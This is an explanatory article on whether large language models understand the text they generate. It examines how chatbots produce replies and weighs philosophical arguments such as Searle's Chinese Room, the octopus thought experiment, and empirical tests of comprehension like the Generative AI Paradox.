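# Whether large language models understand the text they generate, and how dialogue tests comprehension

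## What does it mean to ask whether a chatbot understands?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most models then get further training in following instructions. A chatbot is a product in which a person exchanges written or spoken messages with such a model; ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is the best known. Chatbots usually reply fluently and to the point, and people disagree about whether this shows any understanding. The disagreement began before large language models existed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a behavioural test for machine thought, and in 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no amount of correct behaviour would be enough. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) say the field remains deeply divided, and cite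 a 2022 survey in which about half of the language technology researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The dispute is partly about models and partly about the word "understand", and a short exchange shows how the two get mixed up. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) told ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, that they had dropped a violin on a bottle and it broke. "It" could be either object. The chatbot offered sympathy for the broken violin and remarked that violins are delicate. When they objected that the bottle had broken, not the violin, the chatbot apologised for misunderstanding and retold the accident with the bottle broken.

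The first reply is weak evidence of anything, since a person who guessed "violin" would also have understood the English. The chatbot could have asked a clarifying question to settle what the user meant before answering, but people often don't ask one either. The user's objection is what conversation analysts call third position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the other person's reply has revealed. The chatbot's second reply is correct but harder to interpret, because the user had just stated the right answer. A system that grasped what had happened would write that reply, but so might one that is good at apologising and working the user's latest words into its next sentence, which is roughly how Pütz and Esposito explain it.

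### How a chatbot produces a turn

Choosing between those explanations takes some knowledge of the machinery. A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts into three numbers. From the sequence of tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

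P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software uses a selection rule to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the turn. At each step, the network's attention mechanism uses information from earlier in the text to process the current token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far ends in "I'm sorry to hear about your", and that the model gives "violin" a probability of 0.7, "bottle" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. Always choosing the most likely token produces "violin", while sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities produces "bottle" one time in five. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing what a model has learned, which is the whole distribution, with the particular sample a user happens to see. The warning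 applies to drawing conclusions from a single conversation, because the same model, given the same sentence about the violin, might have produced the right word on another run.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that pretraining sets. The training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.0. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection.

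That penalty does not measure truth or meaning, and sceptics often conclude that it cannot produce anything like understanding. Keller and Eisenmann object that a simple goal does not imply simple processing. They point out that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The objection is sound, but it only removes an argument against understanding. Researchers still have to examine a particular model to find out whether it has developed rich internal processing.

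Pretraining alone produces a system that continues texts. To turn it into a conversational partner, developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then use people's judgments of its replies, called training feedback, to make the preferred kind more likely. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it can't be removed to reveal a neutral model underneath. The ready apology in the violin exchange probably owes much to this later training. Many newer models are also trained to produce "reasoning" tokens before they answer, which GPT-3.5 did not do. They generate this reasoning in the same loop, one token at a time.

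In-conversation feedback is a user's response to the model's last reply, such as "No, the bottle broke." It doesn't change the model's weights unless the company later adds the logged conversation to its training data. Within the conversation, it has an effect only because it becomes part of the text that the model processes next.

### The transcript

That text is the transcript, the conversation so far. When a user types a first message, A, the chatbot's software passes it to the model, which generates a reply, B. When the user replies with C, the software sends the model A + B + C, not just C, and the model generates D. In the violin case, the first request contains one sentence. The second contains three items: the same sentence, the chatbot's sympathy and the user's correction. If the user then asked how to pick up the glass, the third request would contain five items.

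The model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. The developer sends the first three lines together and the model supplies the fourth. The developer wrote all three lines, including "Who's there?", which is labelled as the assistant's, and the model continues from them anyway. Anthropic documents the same arrangement for its Claude models. So when a chatbot apologises for having misread a sentence, the model is relying on words that appear under the chatbot's name in the transcript, and has no separate memory of taking "it" to mean the violin.

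Pütz and Esposito borrow the word "amnesic" for this and contrast it with people, who forget the exact words of a conversation but remember what they thought their partner was doing. The contrast is real, but starting afresh from a complete transcript only determines where the information about the conversation is stored. The model may or may not use that information to reconsider the violin once it has the correction, and more generally, what it works out on each pass remains an open question.

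A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens that one request can involve, including the reply. GPT-3.5 had a window of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so the start of a long conversation could stop fitting, and a tester could easily mistake the result for a failure to comprehend. Larger windows have since made this problem rare. In March 2026, Anthropic announced windows of a million tokens, about 240 times as many, in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. By November 2026, the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had windows of about that size, according to *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*, a list by the software vendor Morph. However, a model with a large window may not use it well. On a test of recall from long texts, Anthropic reported a score of 78.3% for Opus 4.6 with a million tokens and called this the best result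 among frontier models.

Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends compaction, which replaces older material with a summary, for conversations that outgrow even these windows. A chatbot that works from a summary has something closer to the gist that people remember, so the contrast between gist and transcript does not always hold. In OpenAI's guide, developers send back the model's reasoning items along with its replies, so the text for the next turn can include more than the visible conversation.

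A chatbot no longer starts every conversation from nothing. Lin distinguishes three places where information can be: the weights, which hold it in a compressed and imperfect form and stay fixed while people use the product; the current context; and storage outside the model, such as user profiles and logs of earlier conversations. The software selects pieces from this storage and inserts them into the model's input. If M stands for those pieces, the model now receives M + A + B + C. If a user mentioned last month that she plays the violin, the chatbot may seem to remember it. The model is still stateless, because the product around it stores the memory.

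### Four senses of "understand"

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing "does it understand?" with "does system S understand target T?". S needs to be specified because it could be a trained model by itself, a model with tools and stored notes, or a model together with the person who prompts it, and the answers can differ. T needs to be specified too, since a system might handle English syntax well and falling objects badly. The paper then sorts philosophers' and psychologists' accounts of understanding, and its scheme yields four senses that matter for chatbots.

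On one view, which goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, understanding the word "bottle" means being able to use it appropriately in different contexts. Conversation gives direct evidence of this ability, because it consists of using words appropriately, but it is hard to know how far to generalise from that evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues invoke an old distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what shows on one occasion. A single answer is weak evidence of competence, since a chatbot can succeed once without having the capacity, and a failure may have more to do with the wording of the question.

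Understanding a text can mean having an internal model of what it describes. Chen and colleagues illustrate this sense with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, yet many people would say that EQUATION understands falling better because it contains the relation between time and distance. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP can't answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

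*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing itself, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that current systems often meet this standard, but in a "fractured" way, with little that unifies the parts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the internal side of understanding into three levels. At the lowest, a network has one internal feature for the many appearances of a single thing. At the middle level, it connects features into facts and tracks how they change. At the top, it replaces a mass of memorised facts with a compact procedure. The violin exchange calls for the middle level because it involves two objects, one of which is now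 in pieces.

A conversation can provide only indirect evidence of understanding. New cases like the 2.5 seconds help because a system without the relation has to fail on some of them. Researchers must look inside the network for direct evidence. They could train a small classifier to identify, from the model's internal activity, which object it represents as broken, then alter that activity and check whether the reply changes. Altering the activity matters because, as van Duijn and colleagues caution, a model may hold information that it never uses.

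Asking whether a chatbot understands can mean asking whether its words refer to things in the world, for example whether "bottle" is about bottles when a chatbot produces it. Philosophers call this connection between words and things outside language "symbol grounding". On one account, the connection comes from history. People can refer to Napoleon because their community's use of the name traces back to him, and a model trained on that community's texts might inherit the connection. Other accounts require perception and action, or an intention to communicate. Durt argues in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that models relate text only to surrounding text, which he calls co-text, whereas people relate it to the situations in which they live and use words.

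Conversation is nearly useless for deciding whether a chatbot understands. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A second Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If the system understands the first woman and not the second, the difference lies entirely in its past, and no transcript could reveal that difference.

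**Conscious grasp.** Some hold that understanding, or at least some kinds of it, involves conscious experience. Chen and colleagues quote the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, meaning that the daughter has not experienced it, even if she knows the word. There is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. A chatbot's own statements are weak evidence, because its training text contains many descriptions of how it feels to understand something. Even in people, the feeling of having understood is an unreliable guide to whether they have.

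Conversation is therefore a good test of the first sense and a limited test of the second. We can use "comprehension" for what it can test, which is the ability to take from a text what it says and use it correctly afterwards. "Understanding" can keep its wider, disputed meaning, which for some people also includes reference, intentions or experience. Lin similarly distinguishes functional understanding, which he thinks current models show to a substantial degree in bounded domains, from human understanding, which he thinks they lack.

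### Two readings of fluent dialogue

People interpret a chatbot's fluent dialogue in two ways. Some take it as a sign of comprehension and think the chatbot replies fittingly because the model has understood what the user said. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is in line with this view, pairing the two abilities in the phrase "ability to understand and generate natural language text". Others separate understanding from generating and see fluent dialogue as skill at taking part in communication. Pütz and Esposito base this second view on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication does not require the partners to share thoughts. It takes place when a receiver draws some meaning from a message, so a partner with no thoughts can contribute as long as its contributions are informative and fit the occasion.

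The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens if the user explains that the bottle broke, then asks whether tonight's concert can go ahead. If the model has comprehended the correction, it should treat the violin as probably playable, though worth checking after a fall onto glass, however the user phrased the correction. If it mainly picks up cues from the user, it should succeed less consistently, depending on how much of the answer the user's words contain. If a chatbot passed such tests reliably, in new situations and with many wordings, the second reading would be harder to defend. Its defenders could still deny that the chatbot refers to anything or experiences anything, but it would be hard to say what comprehension it lacked.

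## Can a system trained on text understand what words mean?

Several philosophers argue that a chatbot might pass every test of that kind and still understand nothing. Searle's argument would apply to any computer program. Others apply only to a program that has learned from text, or depend on details of how language models work, which researchers can check.

### Searle's Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Roger Schank's programs at Yale could infer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions eating, because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

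Searle imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English that tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which shapes handed in. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the shapes he hands back answers. He supposes that the rules are so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The argument then needs two premises:

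1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man understands no Chinese.

So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and a computer that runs it has nothing the man lacks.

Searle denies only that a system could understand solely because it runs the right program. In his view, the program does not supply intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something, such as hamburgers. He thinks that machines can think, since he counts human beings as a kind of machine, and he leaves open whether something with a different chemistry could think too.

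The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the entire system of man, rules, notes and stored symbols might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, nothing in him would either. That last inference is weak. A person's visual system works out distances from small differences between two retinal images, yet most people have no idea how to do the calculation. Searle's stronger objection is that the systems reply begs the question. Its supporters credit the system with understanding because its answers are good, but whether good answers suffice is the point in dispute. Searle hasn't shown that the whole system lacks understanding, and the reply gives no independent reason to think it has any.

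The Chinese room also leads people to picture a patient clerk with a thick book, which fits language models badly. A fairly small model has 7 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce a token. A clerk who did one operation a second would take about 440 years to produce a single token. Anyone who feels sure that this process involves no understanding is judging something nobody can picture. This objection wouldn't persuade Searle, because his argument covers any formal program. He also denies that there is understanding in a version where the man operates water pipes that copy every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain.

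Searle assumes perfect conversation from the start, so no conversation could count for or against his conclusion. When critics pointed out that people also judge one another's understanding by behaviour, he replied that he was asking what people attribute to others when they say they understand, not how they know that others understand. His argument is about the connection between words and things and, for many readers, about conscious grasp as well. It doesn't address comprehension in the testable sense, since by Searle's own description the room works out what the hamburger story implies and answers correctly.

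### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, rather than only to the people who read them. He gave the example of a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters they look up leads only to more strings, never to a meaning. Harnad proposed attaching the names of categories to sensory representations, so that a system's word "bottle" would be tied to whatever lets it recognize bottles by sight.

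Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad was concerned only with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks. Harnad also expected engineers to be able to solve the problem. Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so the problem needs restating for them. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Coelho Mollo and Millière separate several things that people call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links words to perception and action. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it is about, and they think it can exist without any senses. It requires that an internal state carry information about the thing through a suitable causal connection, and that the system's history, including a model's training, have given the state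 the function of carrying that information.

*Language Writ Large*, published by Harnad in 2024, still attributes ChatGPT's deficiency to its lack of direct sensorimotor grounding. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful models also process images, audio or video, so this lack is now a matter of degree. Adding a camera is a step towards meeting Harnad's requirement, though a model that has processed pictures of bottles has still never handled one. Searle's argument does not count this as progress towards understanding. He had already considered putting the computer inside a robot, and replied that the camera would only send more Chinese symbols to the man in the room.

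A language model's lack of senses can show up in conversation. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if she would believe the label. Other researchers later found that many errors of this kind disappeared once they spelled out what a person can see through a transparent bag. The model apparently could keep track of beliefs but lacked a fact that is obvious to anyone who has looked through plastic. That a sentence of text could supply this fact suggests that some of what people learn through their senses can also be learned from words.

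Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, deny that words could ever be enough. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use it to convey. One pair might join the words "Open the window!" to the speaker's wish that somebody open a particular window. To understand is to get from e to i. Their argument has three premises:

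1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone carries too little information for anyone to learn the relation.

It follows that a language model does not learn meaning, however much text it processes.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict how one of them replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the woman on the other island invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope and can only offer stock praise. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon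 out of sticks, it has nothing useful to tell her.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predicted how a conversation would go. They expected a system that learned only from form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep producing new things to talk about. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", which seemed to support their prediction at the time. Chatbots in 2026 readily give sensible advice about bears or catapults.

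This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument as stated, because its second premise is false of those chatbots. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, and they exempt systems that learn from anything more. They name dialogues marked with signs of success as a possible source of meaning, and training feedback is close to that. They also argue that a model trained only on Java code has no way to learn what the code does when it runs, but they accept that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs and so give partial grounding to a learner that can interpret them. Ordinary prose contains many similar pairings, such as recipes followed by comments on how the cake turned out. Models now also run code and get the results back, as van Duijn and colleagues describe. The octopus argument may still be right about pure text predictors,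 which few people use.

In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". Some people use the phrase to mean that a model writes without communicative intent, which restates the octopus argument. Others mean that models only repeat or reshuffle their training text. That is a factual claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the gold-medal-level results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that Keller and Eisenmann cite, because those results required solving new problems.

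### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. Many words have meaning without anything to point at, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine". Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps people have seen, because they can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or scented stamps for intelligent ants. These would all be stamps because somebody pays for them and attaches them to letters to get the letters delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them, because they already connected the concept of a stamp with payment.

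On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. People's concepts shape what they write, so a system that learns to predict their texts can recover some of those relations. If so, language models already have part of what gives human concepts their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others. The octopus then has part of the concept but not all of it, like people who used the word "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition.

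Whether text carries enough information is an empirical question, and Piantadosi and Hill cite studies that bear on it. One group found that a model trained on text alone had recovered key facts about which colours are close to which. Another found that a few examples were enough to line up a model's internal structure with the actual structure of colour. These results suggest that similarity among words is not as weak a reflection of meaning as Bender and Koller claimed.

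Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that relations do not determine what they relate. For example, a sentence of the form "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. An electrical circuit has the same pattern if its lamp lights only when both switches are on, but the lamp doesn't mean "and". They think the relations among a model's vectors likewise don't determine what the vectors mean.

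This works well for "and" because so many things fit a pattern with two inputs. Far fewer fit a web of relations that connects bottles to glass, corks, thirst, recycling and broken violins. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer a harder case, in an argument against a different opponent. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of its texts matched those of English, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. But it's hard to see how such a community would write the same texts. If "bottle" meant violin there, people would write about tuning their bottles. For the texts to match, these people would have to live on a duplicate Earth, among things that behave just like ours, and the difference in meaning would then come from which planet the words were used on.

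Conversation is decent evidence about conceptual roles, which belong to the second sense of understanding, an internal model of what words describe. A tester could ask whether a glass stamp would survive a sorting machine, and a system that understood stamps poorly would eventually get such a question wrong. Piantadosi and Hill would still want to examine the system's internal states. They hold that nobody can tell what a system means from its architecture or training data, only from how those states relate to one another, and a conversation shows those relations indirectly.

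### Meaning from the history of a word

The duplicate Earth thought experiment comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could be produced. In one, ants crawling in the sand trace it by accident, and in the other, a student named Luke sends it in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's claim is about Giuseppe Peano even though all he knows of Peano comes from one false sentence he read.

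Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history, as in the Napoleon example, and a model's words refer in the same way if the model counts as a member of the community that uses them. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does, but they think a chatbot's ordinary-looking conversation counts somewhat in favour of membership. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy can refer to things he has never encountered.

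The argument deals well with the objection that models have never touched a bottle, but it requires very little for reference. Luke refers to Peano even though his only true beliefs about him are trivial, such as that people call him Peano. By the same standard, a chatbot's "bottle" could refer to bottles even if the model had no idea that they break. Externalism therefore answers sceptics about reference but doesn't show that models comprehend anything. A transcript can't settle the matter either, for the same reason as with the two patients called Alex.

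Rhee accepts the history but asks what the model does with it, such as how it keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas. People can't inspect one another's private links between words and things. They judge that someone is talking about Paris from how the person uses the name, draws distinctions and accepts corrections. If that is the right standard, conversation counts as evidence. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which they take from human writing and store as numerical relations.

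Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe much the same route, from the world through human writing to a model's output, and reach a less generous verdict. Models do not solve the grounding problem, they argue, but circumvent it by using content that people have already grounded. They also offer a standard for success. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the propositions that a reader takes from the model's output. The output is sound if

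P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and anything outside the human set is a hallucination. If the sources support only "the bottle broke" and the chatbot adds that the bottle was antique, the addition is a hallucination even if it happens to be true. A falsehood that reliable sources share is not one. Anybody with access to the sources can check a conversation against this standard. What no check could show is whether a model with a perfect record refers to things or only exploits the reference of others. Mandelkern and Linzen differ from Floridi and colleagues mostly over what to call the route, and they could agree about every step of it.

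### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that history is not enough. Their own argument against meaningful outputs is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

The argument for the first premise uses a story about a woman called Sita, who sees an object stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a bat used in sports. Everyone else naturally hears a true sentence, yet most people would judge that what Sita said is false, so her intention must have helped to fix what "bat" meant. Pronouns often work the same way. The user's intention settled what "it" meant in the violin example.

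Names are a harder case, because Luke can refer to someone without knowing whom he means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a remark by Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism. A person who hears the name Napoleon and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To inherit a name's reference, a speaker has to intend to use it as others do. A name's history alone is also a poor guide to its reference when many people share the name. If "Muhammad" mostly referred to a famous boxer in a model's training text, a crude externalist would have to accept that a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score was talking about the boxer.

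Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, provided a small child could have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require a conscious resolution either. They say a speaker has implicit beliefs about what words mean if she has internal representations that correspond to the words and model what the words stand for. She has an implicit intention if such a representation explains what she then says. The two sides nearly agree on the first premise, so the dispute depends mostly on the second.

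Hattiangadi and Schoubye mistakenly write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could distinguish the two meanings. The vector is the same only at the first step, when the software looks up a starting vector for the token. Keller and Eisenmann explain that this starting vector may carry features of both kinds of bat, and that the attention layers can then remove the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". The mistake matters because an internal state that stood for the animal and steered the model's next words would come close to being an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, and researchers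 can look for such states by experimenting inside models.

Their other reasons are less open to correction but not decisive. Tokens often don't match meaningful units, as with "appiness", but later processing can combine them. They also argue that because the same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, it has no way of knowing that its vectors encode language. But nerve cells also carry much the same kind of electrical pulse whether the signal began in the eye or the ear. They could fall back on arguing that a model's two "bat" vectors reflect only the words that appear around "bat" and have nothing to do with bats, but the second premise would then depend on the grounding problem again.

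Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that bats can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bats" means in that reply. In their account, the user supplies an "ersatz meaning" by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and can learn something true that way. No conversation could count against this view, because if the chatbot added that it meant the animal, the user would have to supply an ersatz meaning for that statement too.

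### Use between unequal partners

Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein look for meaning in shared activities, such as giving orders or telling jokes, which he called language games. Bender and Koller interpret the "use" in "meaning is use" as what people do with words to convey their intentions to others. They argue that the distribution of words in a collection of texts only records this use, so a model that has absorbed the patterns in billions of sentences has not thereby absorbed their meaning.

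Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, finds that most Wittgensteinian work on language models is about whether the machine is a genuine player in the language game. One of the philosophers he surveys concluded that behaviour alone could not settle this. Fenoglio instead asks where in the exchange meaning arises, and he places it on the human side. He combines Luhmann's account of communication with the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge. He gives three conditions that make an exchange with a chatbot asymmetric: only the receiver enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and a reply has whatever standing people give it. In the violin exchange, the user decided that the first reply was wrong, and nobody could hold the chatbot to its apology.

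The first condition looks false as a description of behaviour. Chatbots often correct their users, and compilers reject faulty code without supervision. Fenoglio could reply that these corrections have authority only because people grant it, which is the kind of claim he intends. His criterion is about position, and he says that no behaviour could satisfy it, however capable the system is. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an AI system such a position.

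However, having a position in a practice is different from understanding it. A spectator at a trial can't testify, object or rule on anything, but may follow every word. Even if Fenoglio is right about who is responsible for what a chatbot writes, as he may well be, that would leave open whether the model had worked out what broke. He regards that question as secondary, but it is the main one for anyone using conversation to test comprehension.

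### Disagreements about the word and about the facts

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, complain that critics conflate several claims when they deny that models understand. They drop the word "understanding" to avoid disputes about what the word means. Dropping it from some of the disputes above shows how much of each is about the word.

Searle says that a programmed computer understands nothing, whereas he understands German poorly but at least in part. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree with functional, social and causal dimensions, and concludes that models understand language in an elementary sense. If they avoided the word "understand", both sides could accept that a model tracks relations among words, learned them from people and has no biology. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to count as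 understanding. Searle does call it an empirical fact that brains produce intentionality through their particular causal powers, but he offers no way to measure this.

Bender and Koller disagree with Piantadosi and Hill partly over whether the word "meaning" has to include communicative intent. They would still disagree if they settled that definition, because Bender and Koller thought it hopeless to reconstruct what people are talking about from form alone, while Piantadosi and Hill thought text would reveal a good deal of it. The colour results favour Piantadosi and Hill, and so does the transparent bag test, where one more sentence made up for the model's inability to see. But GPT-3.5 had surely processed plenty of text about transparent things before it got the bag wrong, so a model can have information and still not use it when an answer depends on it.

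## Can a model write well what it does not comprehend?

GPT-3.5 could get the transparent-bag question wrong in good English. People tend to treat good prose as a sign that the writer has thought about the subject, because in other people the two usually go together. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call this inference a fallacy. They also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that a model that reasons badly must be a poor model of language. To avoid both mistakes, they distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence.

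### Formal and functional competence

Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. An English speaker with this competence knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" couldn't, and that people say "a beautiful five days in New York" even though "a" doesn't normally go with a plural. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, and it relies on abilities that aren't specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues list formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning, and keeping track of a situation as a story or conversation unfolds. In the violin exchange, knowing that "it" can refer to either object takes formal competence. Guessing which one broke takes world knowledge, and remembering the answer for the rest of the conversation takes situation tracking.

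The distinction comes from brain research. The areas that respond when people listen to, read or produce sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically or listen to music. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, may still be able to play chess and reason about cause and effect.

A language model need not have the same division, since it learns grammar and facts from the same text by the same procedure. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for it in five models. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they found a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task with everything else disabled. If models had a separate language system, the formal circuits would share many parts with one another and few with the functional circuits.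 The formal circuits did share few parts with the functional ones, but they also shared few with one another. Still, when the researchers tried each circuit on the other tasks, circuits did better on tasks of their own type. These models therefore separate formal and functional processing to some degree, but have no single module that produces language by itself.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that models' formal competence in English was close to human level but their functional competence was patchy. One model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86% on a grammar test, compared with 89% for people. Models' handling of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" is an example of form without comprehension. They were sensitive to the grammar of this construction but had trouble with the obvious inference that if the syntax is better, the semantics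 must be better too.

Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence to include retrieving the meanings of words and combining them into the meaning of a sentence, while they count general knowledge of concepts as functional competence. A model with good formal competence therefore already gets some meaning from a text. To try to measure whether it can use that meaning, researchers have asked models questions about the kinds of text they write.

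### The Generative AI Paradox

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking text without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always have to understand a subject before they can write about it like an expert. For a task t, let g be a score for producing answers and u a score for understanding them. The hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

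The hypothesis is that if a person and a model write equally well, the person will understand better, by a margin ε large enough to matter. In an invented example, both write acceptable summaries 90% of the time, but the person can pick the right summary out of a list 95% of the time and the model only 75%. If ε is 10 points, the hypothesis holds for summaries, because the gap in understanding is 20 points.

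They measured understanding (u) in two ways. In the selective test, the model must pick the right answer from a list, for a task it can also do by writing an answer. In the interrogative test, the model writes a text and then answers questions about it.

Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the selective test on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading, summarising, common sense and inference. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. On seven, both models did. On XSUM, a summarising dataset, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong options were summaries of unrelated documents, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate on these harder options.

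That drop is hard to interpret because of how the hard options were made. The researchers changed up to two names or other details in the source document and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version, while people wrote the correct summaries. GPT-4 was therefore choosing between its own text and a human's, and human raters in the same study often preferred GPT-4's answers for their length and elegance. A score of 19% is below chance with five options or fewer, so GPT-4 probably preferred the wrong summaries rather than guessing. It may have judged style instead of checking facts. Accepting summaries that contradicted the document is a practical failure of comprehension, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was unable to find the contradiction. The drop was also much smaller on FaithDial, a set of dialogues and the only other language dataset with options of this kind.

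In the interrogative test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave wrong answers about texts they had just written, and people who read the same texts did better. But testing the hypothesis requires comparing the models with people answering questions about their own writing. West and colleagues assumed that people would be nearly perfect at this and did not measure it. The assumption is plausible for simple questions, but some of the questions were not simple, and authors do lose track of details in long texts.

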